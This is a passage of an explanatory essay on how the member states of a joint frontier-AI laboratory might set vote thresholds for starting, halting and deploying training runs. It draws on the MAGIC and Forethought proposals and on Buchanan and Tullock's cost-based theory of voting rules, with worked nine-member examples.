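# Voting thresholds for starting and stopping dangerous AI work: supermajorities, defaults and veto players

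## What a joint AI laboratory would vote on, and how thresholds work

A joint AI laboratory is a project to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of its day, that several states own and govern together. The member states would vote on when to train a new model, when to put it to use and when to halt work that has become dangerous. Each vote needs a threshold, which is the number or share of votes required to pass a proposal. The start threshold applies to beginning or approving an activity, such as a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or a deployment (the release of a model to its users). The stop threshold applies to halting an activity under way. A founding treaty could set both at the same figure, or make stopping easier or harder than starting. Economists and political scientists have long studied such choices for parliaments, courts and international bodies,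 and their tools also apply to a laboratory.

### The proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out an early version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require cloud-computing companies to enforce the ban.

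Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly partly because a system may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They therefore consider it too late to audit a system after its developer has built it, as many proposals would. Someone has to watch the training run as it happens and be able to abort it, which is easier in one closed facility than in many companies. The case also depends on the ban outside the facility. *Taking control* (2023), which describes the same consortium, argues that a worldwide cap on computing power would let MAGIC do its research without racing competitors.

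MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues include this rule for stopping but no voting rule, so it is unclear who would judge whether the proof had succeeded. *Taking control* leaves that judgement to world leaders and AI experts, who can disagree, so it matters how many of them must accept the proof.

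Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026), a set of research notes, describes a smaller and more American version, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The central note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), names nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC paper.

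Forethought gives two main reasons for such a project. A monopoly, even a short one, would let the developer slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself; the note considers even pauses of a few months very valuable. Shared control would also make it harder for any one country to use the technology to dominate the rest. But a project with many governments could be slow enough to fall behind competitors or incompetent enough to lose control of its systems, and more participants make secrets harder to keep. It would also concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. The note tentatively favours the project but says many of the specifics are likely to be wrong.

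These plans belong to a larger group of proposals, often called "a CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five different concepts behind the phrase. Voting thresholds for dangerous work matter most in the versions where the laboratory builds frontier systems itself.

### What exists at the end of 2026

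No laboratory with MAGIC's monopoly exists. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, says binding international coordination on AI looks difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions.

Seven European states have begun a more modest project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the support of the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and should start operations in the second quarter of 2027. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*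 (2026) had reported plans for a European non-profit laboratory whose funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

EFAI's planned structure resembles a joint laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the states are preparing a public consortium to pool their computing capacity, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit research company. Neither body exists yet. The company's management, rather than the states, will choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The announced research covers models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, and the plan does not restrict what anyone else can train. Libnanews reports no voting rules for the consortium, but EFAI's owners will need some if they ever have to decide whether to halt a dangerous run.

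### The decisions at stake

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a purely American project, describes the decisions in more detail. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what a system may do. At each checkpoint in development, the project would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the next stage is acceptably safe. Between checkpoints, both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

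Her design already treats the two directions differently: going ahead takes the board's consent, while a pause can begin lower down. In a laboratory of states, the same difference would appear as two numbers. The members would vote on at least these matters:

- whether to begin a training run, or let it pass a checkpoint;
- whether to halt a run under way;
- whether to deploy a finished model, and whether to withdraw it later;
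- whether to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Some mistakes on these matters are harder to reverse than others. A laboratory that halts a run loses time but can resume it, while nobody can recall weights once outsiders have copied them. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deployment, the release of weights, the choice of the company that does the work, and limits on the values the AI should follow. Halting a run is not on the list, although the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

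People's views on whether halting work should take a different number of votes from training or deployment will depend on which risks they fear. Someone who fears an irreversible accident will want starting to require many votes and stopping to require few. If the main fear is that a few members will stop useful work for their own reasons, or that an outside rival will overtake the laboratory, they will want stopping to require more votes than starting, or at least the same number.

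### Counting votes

In a body of *n* members with one vote each, a proposal needs *q* votes to pass. Under a simple majority rule, *q* is the smallest whole number above half of *n*, so five in a body of nine. A supermajority rule requires more than that. With nine members, a two-thirds rule requires six votes, and a three-quarters rule requires seven, because three quarters of nine is 6.75. Unanimity requires all nine. A submajority rule lets fewer than half of the voters make a decision. The US Supreme Court uses one to select its cases. Four of the nine justices can take up an appeal, but deciding it takes a majority.

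The threshold also determines how many members it takes to block a proposal. If *k* members refuse, at most *n* − *k* can vote in favour, and the proposal fails if *n* − *k* is smaller than *q*. The smallest blocking coalition, or group able to keep a proposal from passing, therefore has *n* − *q* + 1 members. In a laboratory with nine members, three can block a proposal that needs seven votes, and one can block a proposal that needs all nine. A high threshold protects members against action they oppose, but it also lets a small group block action that everybody else wants.

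Whether a proposal passes can depend on how votes are weighted and on whether the treaty sets the threshold as a share of votes cast or of all members. If two of nine members are absent, four votes are a majority of the seven cast, but a majority of all members is still five, so under that rule an absence has the same effect as a vote against. To see the effect of weighting, suppose one member has nine votes and eight others have one each, seventeen in all. A simple majority is nine, so the large member decides alone. Under a two-thirds rule a proposal needs twelve votes, so the large member needs the support of three others, but it can still block any proposal alone. This example is close to Forethought's plan, which would give the United States 52% of the votes.

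### Nine members and one run

From here on, the example is a laboratory with nine imaginary members. Nine is also the number of Forethought's founding members, but here each member has one equal vote. Thresholds are shares of the whole membership. The members are numbered from 1, the most cautious, to 9, the least cautious.

Suppose all members accept the same estimate of the chance that the current run causes a serious accident, but the more cautious members want to halt at lower estimates. Member 1 wants to halt once the estimate reaches 1%, member 2 once it reaches 2%, and so on up to member 9 at 9%. If the estimate is 4.5%, members 1 to 4 want to halt and members 5 to 9 want to continue. For deployment, suppose the members keep the same order of caution, though their limits may differ from those for halting a run.

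Because the members stand in a fixed order, support for a halt always builds up from member 1, and support for going ahead always builds down from member 9. The deciding vote belongs to the pivot, the member whose vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If a halt needs three votes, it passes exactly when member 3 wants it. If a deployment needs seven votes, members 4 through 9 supply only six, so member 3 again has the deciding vote.

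| Votes required, of nine | Type of rule | Smallest blocking coalition | Pivot for starting | Pivot for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Submajority | 7 | Member 7 | Member 3 |
| 5 | Simple majority | 5 | Member 5 | Member 5 |
| 6 | Supermajority (two thirds) | 4 | Member 4 | Member 6 |
| 7 | Supermajority (three quarters) | 3 | Member 3 | Member 7 |
| 9 | Unanimity | 1 | Member 1 | Member 9 |

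Real states would be harder to rank. A government might be bold about training but cautious about deployment, and governments would argue about the estimate itself. The fixed order is still useful because it isolates the effect of a threshold.

A threshold alone does not determine the outcome, however. One also has to know what happens when a proposal fails. The status quo is the state of affairs at the moment of the vote: here, a run in progress. The reversion point is what happens if no proposal passes, and it need not be the status quo. Keep the estimate at 4.5%, with four members for halting and five for continuing, and let every proposal need six votes. If the proposal is to halt the run, it gets four votes and fails, and the run goes on. Now suppose that the treaty gives each run a permit that expires after thirty days unless the members renew it. The proposal is then to renew, it gets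 five votes, it fails too, and the run stops. No member has changed its mind and the threshold is the same. (Under a simple majority the run would continue in both cases, since five votes defeat the halt and also carry the renewal.)

### Choosing the rule before the votes

If the members picked their thresholds during a dispute over a particular run, each would favour the number that gave it the result it wanted. Constitutional choice theory, the branch of economics and political science that studies how groups choose their rules, therefore considers the choice before such disputes arise. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A rule will govern many votes over many years, and a member cannot foresee which side it will take in each, so it has to consider how the rule will serve its interests overall. Members with opposed interests in any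 single vote may therefore agree on a rule.

Suppose the laboratory's nine members expect a split like the one above, four for halting and five for continuing, and must choose between a stop threshold of four votes and one of five. A threshold of four halts the run against the will of five members, while a threshold of five lets it continue against the will of four. A member that considers itself equally likely to end up in any of the nine places has a 5/9 chance of losing under the first rule and a 4/9 chance under the second. If losing is equally bad either way, it should choose five. But if living with an unwanted run is twice as bad as losing a wanted one, the expected loss is 4/9 × 2 = 8/9 with a threshold of five and 5/9 with a threshold of four. Every member in this position should then choose four, even though some will later regret it.

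The members no longer agree once they know their places. Member 9 will vote to continue whenever the estimate is below 9%. It gains nothing from a low stop threshold, however much an unwanted run would hurt the others, so it will insist on a high one.

A state that leads in AI is in much the same position. It can predict that a halt will usually interrupt its own companies and put its lead at risk. Chatham House describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and it can stay out of a joint project more easily than most members could. Forethought accepts this and justifies giving the United States a majority of votes on grounds of political feasibility, because the likely alternative is American dominance without any joint project. A treaty on those terms would be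 a bargain between states that know their strength, so the argument from uncertainty gives it little support.

When a government signs, it would still have some uncertainty about how cautious it will later be. Capability doesn't determine caution, and a leading state might become member 1, the most cautious, overnight if its own engineers found alarming behaviour in a model. How much this uncertainty helps depends on when states negotiate. Chatham House thinks durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, and by then each government would have a much better idea of what it would lose from a halt.

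## How a threshold to start and a threshold to stop combine

Members who want halting to be easier than starting have to set two thresholds, and the effect of each depends on the other because the same governments vote on both questions. A government that opposes a run will normally vote against starting it and for halting it. The derivation below is simple arithmetic for the nine-member example, not a result from the literature.

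Suppose *y* of the *n* members support the run and the other *n* − *y* oppose it. For now, assume that nobody abstains and that nobody's opinion depends on whether the run has already started. Call the start threshold *qS* and the stop threshold *qT*. A start passes if *y* ≥ *qS*. A halt passes if *n* − *y* ≥ *qT*, which is the same as *y* ≤ *n* − *qT*. Both thresholds are therefore cut-offs on the number of members who support the run. They meet without a gap or an overlap when *n* − *qT* is one less than *qS*, that is, when *qS* + *qT* = *n* + 1, which is ten for nine members.

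### Three pairs

The pair (7, 3) means seven votes to start and three to stop. These add up to ten. A start passes with seven or more supporters and a halt passes with six or fewer, so every split has exactly one result. In effect, the two thresholds form a single requirement that seven members support the run for as long as it lasts. Member 3 is the pivot for both starting and stopping. If the members halt at the risk estimates given earlier, the run is allowed while the estimate is below 3% and stops once it reaches 3%.

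The pair (7, 5) adds up to twelve. With five or six supporters, neither a start nor a halt can pass, so the present state persists. Suppose the members start a run at an estimate of 2.5%, with seven in favour, and the estimate then climbs to 4.5%. Only five members still want the run, too few to have started it, but the four opponents are too few to halt it. The run continues until the estimate reaches 5%, and once halted it cannot resume until the estimate drops below 3%. Two laboratories with the same members and the same evidence could therefore be in opposite states because their histories differ. A laboratory might want this gap for the same reason thermostats have one, which is to avoid switching on and off with every small change.

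With (6, 2), the thresholds add up to only eight, so when six or seven members support the run, there are enough votes both to start it and to stop it. Two members could halt a run and six could restart it the same day. This could happen repeatedly, and the outcome would depend on which side voted last.

| Members who want the run | (7, 3) | (7, 5) | (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
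| 7 | Runs | Runs | Both votes can pass |
| 6 | Stops | Present state persists | Both votes can pass |
| 5 | Stops | Present state persists | Stops |
| 0 to 4 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The treaty could end the back-and-forth with a priority rule, but that makes one of the two thresholds irrelevant. If halts take priority, any two opponents can keep the run off, so it needs eight supporters and the start threshold of six no longer matters. If starts take priority, six supporters can keep the run going, so it takes four opponents to stop it and the stop threshold of two no longer matters. As a compromise, the treaty could bar restart proposals for thirty days after a halt, so that two members could delay the run but not end it. It would also have to limit repeat halts, or the same two members could vote for another halt on the thirty-first day and turn their delay into a veto.

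The pairs (8, 4), (7, 3) and (6, 2) all make stopping easier than starting, and all have a gap of four votes between the thresholds, but they produce different results. Under (8, 4), splits with six or seven supporters decide nothing. Under (6, 2), those splits allow both decisions, and under (7, 3), every split has exactly one result. The sum of the two thresholds determines how many splits are undecided or allow both decisions, and the gap determines where on the scale those splits lie. For example, (7, 5) and (8, 4) both add up to twelve and leave two splits undecided, but those splits have five and six supporters under (7, 5) and six and seven under (8, 4). A government told only that "stopping will be easier than starting" therefore can't tell which splits, if any, would be undecided or allow both decisions.

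### Symmetric and asymmetric supermajorities

The usual supermajority rule has one threshold, and the status quo remains if a proposal falls short of it. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) calls such rules asymmetric because they privilege the status quo. Symmetric supermajority rules hold both options to the same high threshold and produce a tie when neither reaches it. Vermeule cites *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) on symmetric rules, which that paper defends against the complaint that supermajorities favour the status quo.

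In the laboratory, a symmetric rule could be (7, 7). Starting and halting would each take seven votes, and any split with three to six supporters would be a tie. Goodin and List prove that a rule can have any two, but never all three, of the properties one might want: it gives minorities a veto, it treats both options alike (one of the conditions in May's theorem on majority rule), and it leaves nothing undecided unless the votes are exactly even. They also show that if a rule settles every uneven split, the number of members needed to block a start and the number needed to block a halt must add up to at least *n*. If three of nine members can block a start, it must take at least six to block a halt. Under (7, 5) it takes only five, so some uneven splits remain undecided.

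A run is either going or not, however, so the laboratory can't leave a tie open. If the present state persists, (7, 7) strongly favours whatever is already happening, even though it sets the same threshold for starting and halting. Three members are enough to keep a run going if they support it, or to prevent it from starting if they oppose it.

Goodin and List accept that leaving a matter undecided has consequences, and they would send ties to a separate procedure. In a federal system, for example, lower levels of government could decide whatever the higher level left open. Sometimes a middle outcome is also possible. They imagine a state that licenses a drug for a mild complaint only if it is 90% certain that the drug works, bans it only if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise leaves it on sale without official approval. A laboratory could similarly send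 tied votes to a technical board, or let a disputed run continue at a smaller scale.

Their appendix also describes a general family of rules with two cut-offs, stated as margins between the votes for and against. A rule belongs to this family if it counts all voters equally, gives a result for every split, and never shifts the result away from a side that gains support. Of the three pairs, (7, 3) and (7, 5) fit, but (6, 2) does not, because the upper cut-off has to lie above the lower one. When the thresholds overlap, the result depends on the order of the votes as well as on the members' opinions.

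### Submajority rules

A stop threshold of two, three or four in a body of nine is a submajority rule. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) collects examples, mostly American. One fifth of the legislators present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, and sixteen senators can file a petition to close a debate. Minorities on certain committees can require the executive branch to disclose information. International organisations often let a defined minority call an emergency session. Vermeule argues that such rules are useful because a minority can force the majority to take a public position and answer for it.

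The US Supreme Court's rule of four for taking up appeals is an example of overlapping thresholds. Four justices can take up a case, but *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) points out that five can dismiss it at any time, even if the other four object. The two thresholds conflict in one split, when four justices want to hear the case and five do not, because they add up to nine rather than the ten needed to give each split a single result. By tradition, the four can ordinarily count on full briefing and oral argument. The majority's restraint serves as a priority rule, although five justices can still dismiss the case.

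Under a submajority rule, a majority that doesn't restrain itself can reverse what the minority has done. Vermeule has two answers to this objection. Other rules or norms can protect the minority's decision, or the institution can use submajority rules only where reversal is impossible or difficult, as with the release of information. A laboratory could therefore give three worried members the right to demand the results of safety tests, since a later vote could not undo the disclosure. But a low threshold for releasing a model's weights would also let a minority make a decision that the majority could not reverse. Only the threshold to start matters in that case, because a vote to stop has no effect once the weights are out.

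A low threshold for halting a run would give a minority more power than most existing submajority rules do. According to Vermeule, institutions use formal submajority rules only for setting agendas and for preliminary or procedural matters, and he knows of none that lets a minority enact new substantive rules. He agrees with this limit because minority vetoes are usually justified as protecting a minority with intense feelings from what the majority wants to do to it, which doesn't justify letting the minority forbid the majority's own activities. He also expects enforcement problems, because officials who answer to the majority may ignore or narrow a rule that the majority opposed.

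His argument about vetoes has less force against (7, 3) than it first seems. Requiring seven votes to start a run and three to stop it produces the same results as requiring seven votes to run, which is an ordinary supermajority rule, and the three who stop the run are a blocking coalition. They could also argue that the run is not only the majority's business, because it exposes them to the risk of an accident.

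The enforcement problem is harder to answer. Nobody has to act when a vote to start fails, but when three members halt a live run, the six who want it to continue have to comply, and the data centre may be on the territory of one of them. A stop threshold that seems safe could therefore fail in the case the members wrote it for. A short pause would require less of the majority than an indefinite halt. The rules might let three members suspend a run for a week and force an emergency session, but set a higher threshold for keeping it off after that. This would resemble existing procedural uses and the emergency pause in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

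### Abstentions and empty chairs

The examples so far assume that every member votes. When thresholds are set as numbers of the whole membership, an abstention makes it harder both to start a run and to halt one. Under (7, 3), a start needs seven votes and a halt needs three. If six members favor the run, two oppose it and one abstains, both the start and the halt fail by one vote, so the two thresholds no longer act as a single standing requirement.

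In general, with *a* abstentions, every split of the remaining votes has exactly one result only if the two thresholds add up to *n* − *a* + 1. Two abstentions remove the overlap from (6, 2), and a third leaves one split undecided. If the members want a run to require seven supporters at all times, they should write that as a single rule, under which an abstention always counts against the run.

Thresholds can also be shares of the votes cast. Vermeule shows that the choice of base may matter more than the size of the fraction. If forty members of a body of a hundred vote yes, twenty vote no and forty stay away or abstain, the proposal has two thirds of the votes cast but is eleven votes short of a majority of all members. An intermediate base is the number of members present, which makes an abstention count as a no but gives an absence no effect. The US Senate uses this base for treaties,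 which need the approval of two thirds of the senators present.

If a treaty is unclear about the base used to calculate a majority, its members may discover the problem only in the middle of a dispute. In 2004 the Philippine Senate voted on a minority resolution accusing a politician of fraud, with nine in favour, none against and nine abstentions. The minority declared victory, but the Senate's president ruled that the vote was a tie and that the resolution had failed.

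Suppose the laboratory requires three quarters of the votes cast to start a run, one third to halt one, and a quorum of five members. With all nine voting, a start takes seven votes and a halt takes three, as before. With five voting, four members can start a run and two can stop one. Vermeule worries about minorities that gather their members on a day when much of the majority is away. He compares rules based on the whole membership to insurance because they protect an absent majority from surprise, in exchange for the extra effort of assembling enough votes whenever the majority wants to act.

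Counting votes against the whole membership is a useful protection against a surprise start, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against. In a halt vote, the same rule means that each absence helps the run continue, and members are least likely to have time to assemble in an emergency. Cautious members might therefore want to count start votes against the whole membership and halt votes against the votes cast. Governments more willing to take risks would then have to attend every meeting at which someone might propose a halt, and they could fairly complain about the burden.

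When a threshold is a share of all members, a government can also help defeat a proposal by staying away, and others cannot be sure whether it objected or was busy. Jeremy Bentham condemned this as a betrayal of a deputy's duty. Vermeule is more tolerant, because the pressure an absent voter escapes may come from a narrow interest group rather than the public. A small state that depends on the laboratory's most powerful member might use absence to help block a start without openly opposing that member. But it could also miss a vote to stop a dangerous run, and so help the run continue without having to defend that choice.

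Fixed thresholds cause a different problem when a laboratory gains members, as Forethought's plan would allow. If three countries join the original nine and the thresholds stay at seven votes to start and three to stop, their sum is still ten when it should be thirteen. If a run had seven, eight or nine supporters, they could start it and the remaining members could stop it. Setting the thresholds at three quarters and one third of all members would remove this overlap by requiring nine votes to start and four to stop.

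## Setting each threshold by decision costs and external costs

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* offers a method that members can use to choose each threshold. A member that does not yet know which side it will take should estimate what each possible threshold would cost it over many votes, then pick the one with the lowest total cost. As the threshold rises, one part of this cost falls and the other grows.

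### External costs and decision costs

External costs, the costs a member expects to bear from collective decisions taken against its will, fall as the threshold rises. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, starts from an extreme rule under which any one person can commit the whole group. For example, any resident of a town can order road repairs that all taxpayers fund. Residents pay only part of the bill for their own streets, so the town repairs too many roads and everyone pays for work they don't want. If any two residents have to agree, fewer unwanted repairs go ahead, and if three have to agree, fewer still. Under unanimity the expected external cost is zero, because each person can refuse.

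A decision can be unanimous without benefiting everyone directly, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, uses the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. The residents could all agree to a tax that pays the owners to install cleaning equipment. In the laboratory, governments eager to deploy a model could offer a reluctant government more computing time or a larger share of the revenue.

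Decision costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, grow with the threshold. When few votes are enough, a member that asks too much for its vote gets nothing, because the others turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have nobody else to turn to, so each member has a reason to hold out for a large share of the gains. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the eighth chapter, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block a change in permitted land use. A stubborn owner is more likely to accept a reasonable offer than under unanimity, because too few neighbours might join the protest to block the change. Lowering a threshold in the laboratory from nine votes to eight would have a similar effect, since no single government would be indispensable.

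The best threshold minimizes the sum of decision costs and external costs. Simple majority has no special status in this calculation. Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51% of the voters to 49%.

### Why one rule does not suit every decision

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to choose different thresholds for different decisions, because the two costs vary. When a government can change someone's property rights, the possible loss is severe and stays severe unless almost everyone has to agree, so people will accept a great deal of bargaining to get something close to a veto. For ordinary public services, such as schools or fire prevention, losing a vote is less serious and bargaining costs matter more, so people will accept a lower threshold.

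If a government fears an irreversible accident, being outvoted on deployment would probably be worse for it than being outvoted on a halt, so deployment should require more votes. If it fears a rival more, being outvoted on a halt may be just as bad, and under the model it has a reason to ask for a high threshold for stopping.

Other rules can change the costs. Buchanan and Tullock point out that people can accept a lower threshold if the institution limits what a majority can do to particular members. For instance, the laboratory could promise members extra computing time later if a halt interrupts their projects. Halts would then do less harm to those who vote against them, which would make a low stop threshold easier to accept.

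### An illustrative calculation

Buchanan and Tullock draw their curves without giving formulas. The functions and numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of real costs. Suppose that a threshold of *k* votes out of *n* gives each member an expected external cost of *L*(1 − *k*/*n*)² and an expected decision cost of *c*(*k*/*n*)². *L* sets the scale of the external costs, and *c* is the decision cost under unanimity. The total is

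*L*(1 − *k*/*n*)² + *c*(*k*/*n*)².

The sum of decision and external costs is lowest where requiring one more vote would add as much decision cost as it removes in external cost. At that point *L*(1 − *k*/*n*) = *c*(*k*/*n*), so the best share of votes to require is *k*/*n* = *L*/(*L* + *c*).

For deployment, if *L* is 3.5 times *c*, the best share is 3.5/4.5, or seven of nine votes. For a halt, if *L* is half of *c*, the best share is 0.5/1.5, or three of nine votes.

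| Votes required, of nine | Total cost for deployment, as a multiple of *c* | Total cost for a halt, as a multiple of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.67 | **0.33** |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | **0.78** | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The members do not need precise estimates. Missing the best threshold by one vote raises the total by only 6 or 7%. Seven votes are best for deployment as long as *L* is between 2.6 and 5 times *c*, and three are best for a halt while *L* is between about 0.4 and 0.6 times *c*. Unanimity is best only if *L* is more than seventeen times *c*, and a single member should be able to decide if *L* is less than a fifth of *c*. When *L* equals *c*, four and five votes tie.

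If the halt applies to the same activity as the approval, every split has exactly one result, because seven and three happen to add up to ten. If *L* were twice *c* for deployment, the best start threshold would be six. With a stop threshold of three, both votes could then pass when six members were in favour. Members who calculate each threshold separately therefore have to check the sum afterwards.

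### Delay as a decision cost

If a run becomes more dangerous while members bargain over halting it, the decision cost includes that added harm as well as the negotiators' time. Suppose *L* is 10 for a halt, and bargaining alone would cost 10 under unanimity, in the same units. The best threshold is 4.5 votes, so four and five tie. Now suppose that assembling all nine votes would take ten days, that delay grows with the threshold in the same way as the bargaining cost, and that each day of running adds one unit of expected harm. The decision cost under unanimity, *c*, doubles to 20, and the best threshold falls to three. At five units of harm a day, *c* is 60 and the formula gives about 1.3 votes, so any one member should be able to halt the run.

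Delay also does harm before deployment, because the benefits arrive later and a competitor may catch up. If *L* is 35 and *c* is 10, deployment should require seven votes. If fear of a rival raises *c* to 35, the best threshold drops to four or five. Governments that believe they are in a race will therefore think the delay from a high start threshold does more harm, and they may be right by their own estimates.

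A short automatic pause would change the calculation for halts, because the harm would stop growing while the members debate and the remaining cost of delay would be mostly idle computers. The decision cost would return to near its original level, and so would the best threshold for keeping the run off. The model therefore supports the combination suggested earlier, which requires few votes for a brief suspension and more for an indefinite halt.

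### The cost of doing nothing

Unanimity eliminates external costs only if inaction harms nobody. If a halt required all nine votes, one government could keep a run going while the other eight lived with the risk. The philosopher Brian Barry raised the general objection in *Political Argument* (1965), using the example of five passengers in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. Either the smokers or the non-smokers will be disappointed, and if a ban required everyone's consent, the smokers would get their way.

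Buchanan and Tullock partly allow for this. They say decision costs should include the value of bargains that people fail to make, so those costs could include the harm from a failed halt. But the eight governments would suffer that harm because of another member's choice, so it seems odd to say they bear no external cost.

*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Douglas Rae, 1969) asks how many people must agree before a community imposes a policy. In Rae's model, a person loses when the group adopts a policy they oppose or blocks one they support, and both losses count equally. Taylor proved Rae's result that simple majority is the unique best rule in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969). In the laboratory, suppose each of the nine members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. Each member then loses 36% of votes if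 the threshold is five, 45% if it is three or seven, and almost half if it is one or nine.

The answer changes if one way of losing is worse than the other, as in the earlier choice between four and five votes for a halt. The arithmetic used there, which is not part of Rae's result, extends to any split. Let *R* be a member's loss when a run it opposes goes ahead, and *F* its loss when a run it supports does not. If *y* of the nine members support the run, a member equally likely to be any of the nine has a *y*/9 chance of supporting it. Its expected loss is (9 − *y*)*R*/9 if the run goes ahead and *yF*/9 if it does not. Going ahead therefore has the lower expected loss when *y*/9 is greater than *R*/(*R* + *F*).

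This has the same form as the earlier formula, with the cost of a blocked run in place of the cost of bargaining. If an unwanted run is three times as bad as a lost one, the run should have more than 75% support, so it needs seven votes to start and three are enough to stop it. Any ratio between 2 and 3.5 gives the same two thresholds. Because both come from a single comparison, there is no gap or overlap between them. Counting the cost of inaction therefore leads back to simple majority only if the two losses are about equal. The members still have to agree on the ratio, and the bolder governments will object that a high ratio makes the treaty reflect other people's fears.

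Rae took the argument further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), concluding that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. For example, a disputed run will either continue or stop, and either way somebody will not have consented.

### How much depends on the shape of the curves

The thresholds also depend on the squares in the illustrative formulas. If both costs are linear instead, *L*(1 − *k*/*n*) and *c*(*k*/*n*), the same values of *L* and *c* give nine votes for deployment and one for a halt. With cubes in place of squares, they give six and four. Deployment needs more votes than a halt in all three versions, but a treaty that requires six votes to deploy is very different from one that requires nine.

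Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, examines this weakness in general. Buchanan and Tullock usually assume that each additional vote removes less external cost than the one before and adds more decision cost, so the total is lowest at one threshold between the extremes. If each additional vote instead removes more external cost than the one before and adds less decision cost, the total is lowest with either unanimity or no collective decision. Nguyen thinks this could happen because undecided voters are easier to persuade once many others have agreed. Allied governments might behave like this, with the last four following the first five at little extra decision cost. Several thresholds can also tie. In the straight-line version, all of them have the same total cost when *L* equals *c*. The members would then need another criterion, or a further round of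 bargaining, to choose between them.

*The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan 2013) derived the curves from simulated votes among 100 voters in three groups: one that tended to gain from a proposal, one that tended to lose and one in between. The voters sometimes misjudged their own interests. The costs were averaged over a thousand runs for each set of assumptions.

In a single vote, the external cost to a typical voter was roughly level for thresholds below 45, fell steeply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above that. This is because the proposal almost always passed under low thresholds and almost always failed under high ones. Any threshold above about 60 therefore avoided external costs as well as unanimity did, but it did so by blocking almost every proposal. Dougherty and colleagues note that the simulation counted voters' losses but not the gains they missed,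 and suggest that future work should count both.

They then let rejected proposals come back in a more popular form until one passed, with a small cost for each round. When the proposals improved quickly, the total cost was lowest at a threshold of 95 for a typical voter and 99 for a member of the worst-off group. When each improvement was smaller than the last, the best thresholds were 82 and 88. Making each round ten times as costly lowered the best thresholds considerably.

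If a laboratory can vote more than once, a rejected deployment proposal can return with better safeguards, so a demanding start threshold may lead to a better proposal. A motion to halt a run leaves less room for improvement, and the run continues during each extra round of voting. This gives some support for setting the start threshold higher than the stop threshold, provided that revision does make deployments safer.

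Revising a proposal can also increase its external cost. In one simulation, each new version of the proposal helped half the voters and hurt the other half. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 increased the external cost, because a version passed only after the proposals had become more harmful to the losers. A laboratory could face the same problem if the sponsors of a deployment won votes by offering benefits to undecided members and shifting the risks to the rest.

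High thresholds also performed badly when one group regularly mistook good proposals for bad ones. More proposals that would have benefited everyone failed, and the problem was worst at thresholds above 85. Unanimity can therefore fail to select changes that leave nobody worse off, which is what Buchanan and Tullock value it for most. If each of nine governments has an independent 5% chance of misjudging a deployment that is good for all of them, a unanimity rule would block it 37% of the time, while a threshold of seven would block it less than 1% of the time.

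The study's simulated voters do not bargain or hold out for a better offer, which is the behaviour that Buchanan and Tullock expect to make decision costs so high under unanimity. Governments do hold out, so the study's high optimal thresholds may be too high for them.

The economist Dennis Mueller objects to low thresholds because opposing minorities could keep reversing each other's decisions. He therefore adds a jump in decision costs at every threshold of half or below, which usually gives simple majority the lowest total costs. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a submajority rule may apply in one direction only, as with the Supreme Court's rule of four, though that example is imperfect because five justices can still dismiss the case. In the laboratory, the jump would be justified if starting work took six votes and stopping it took two, since the two sides could keep reversing each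 other, but not if the thresholds were seven and three.

### What states stand to lose

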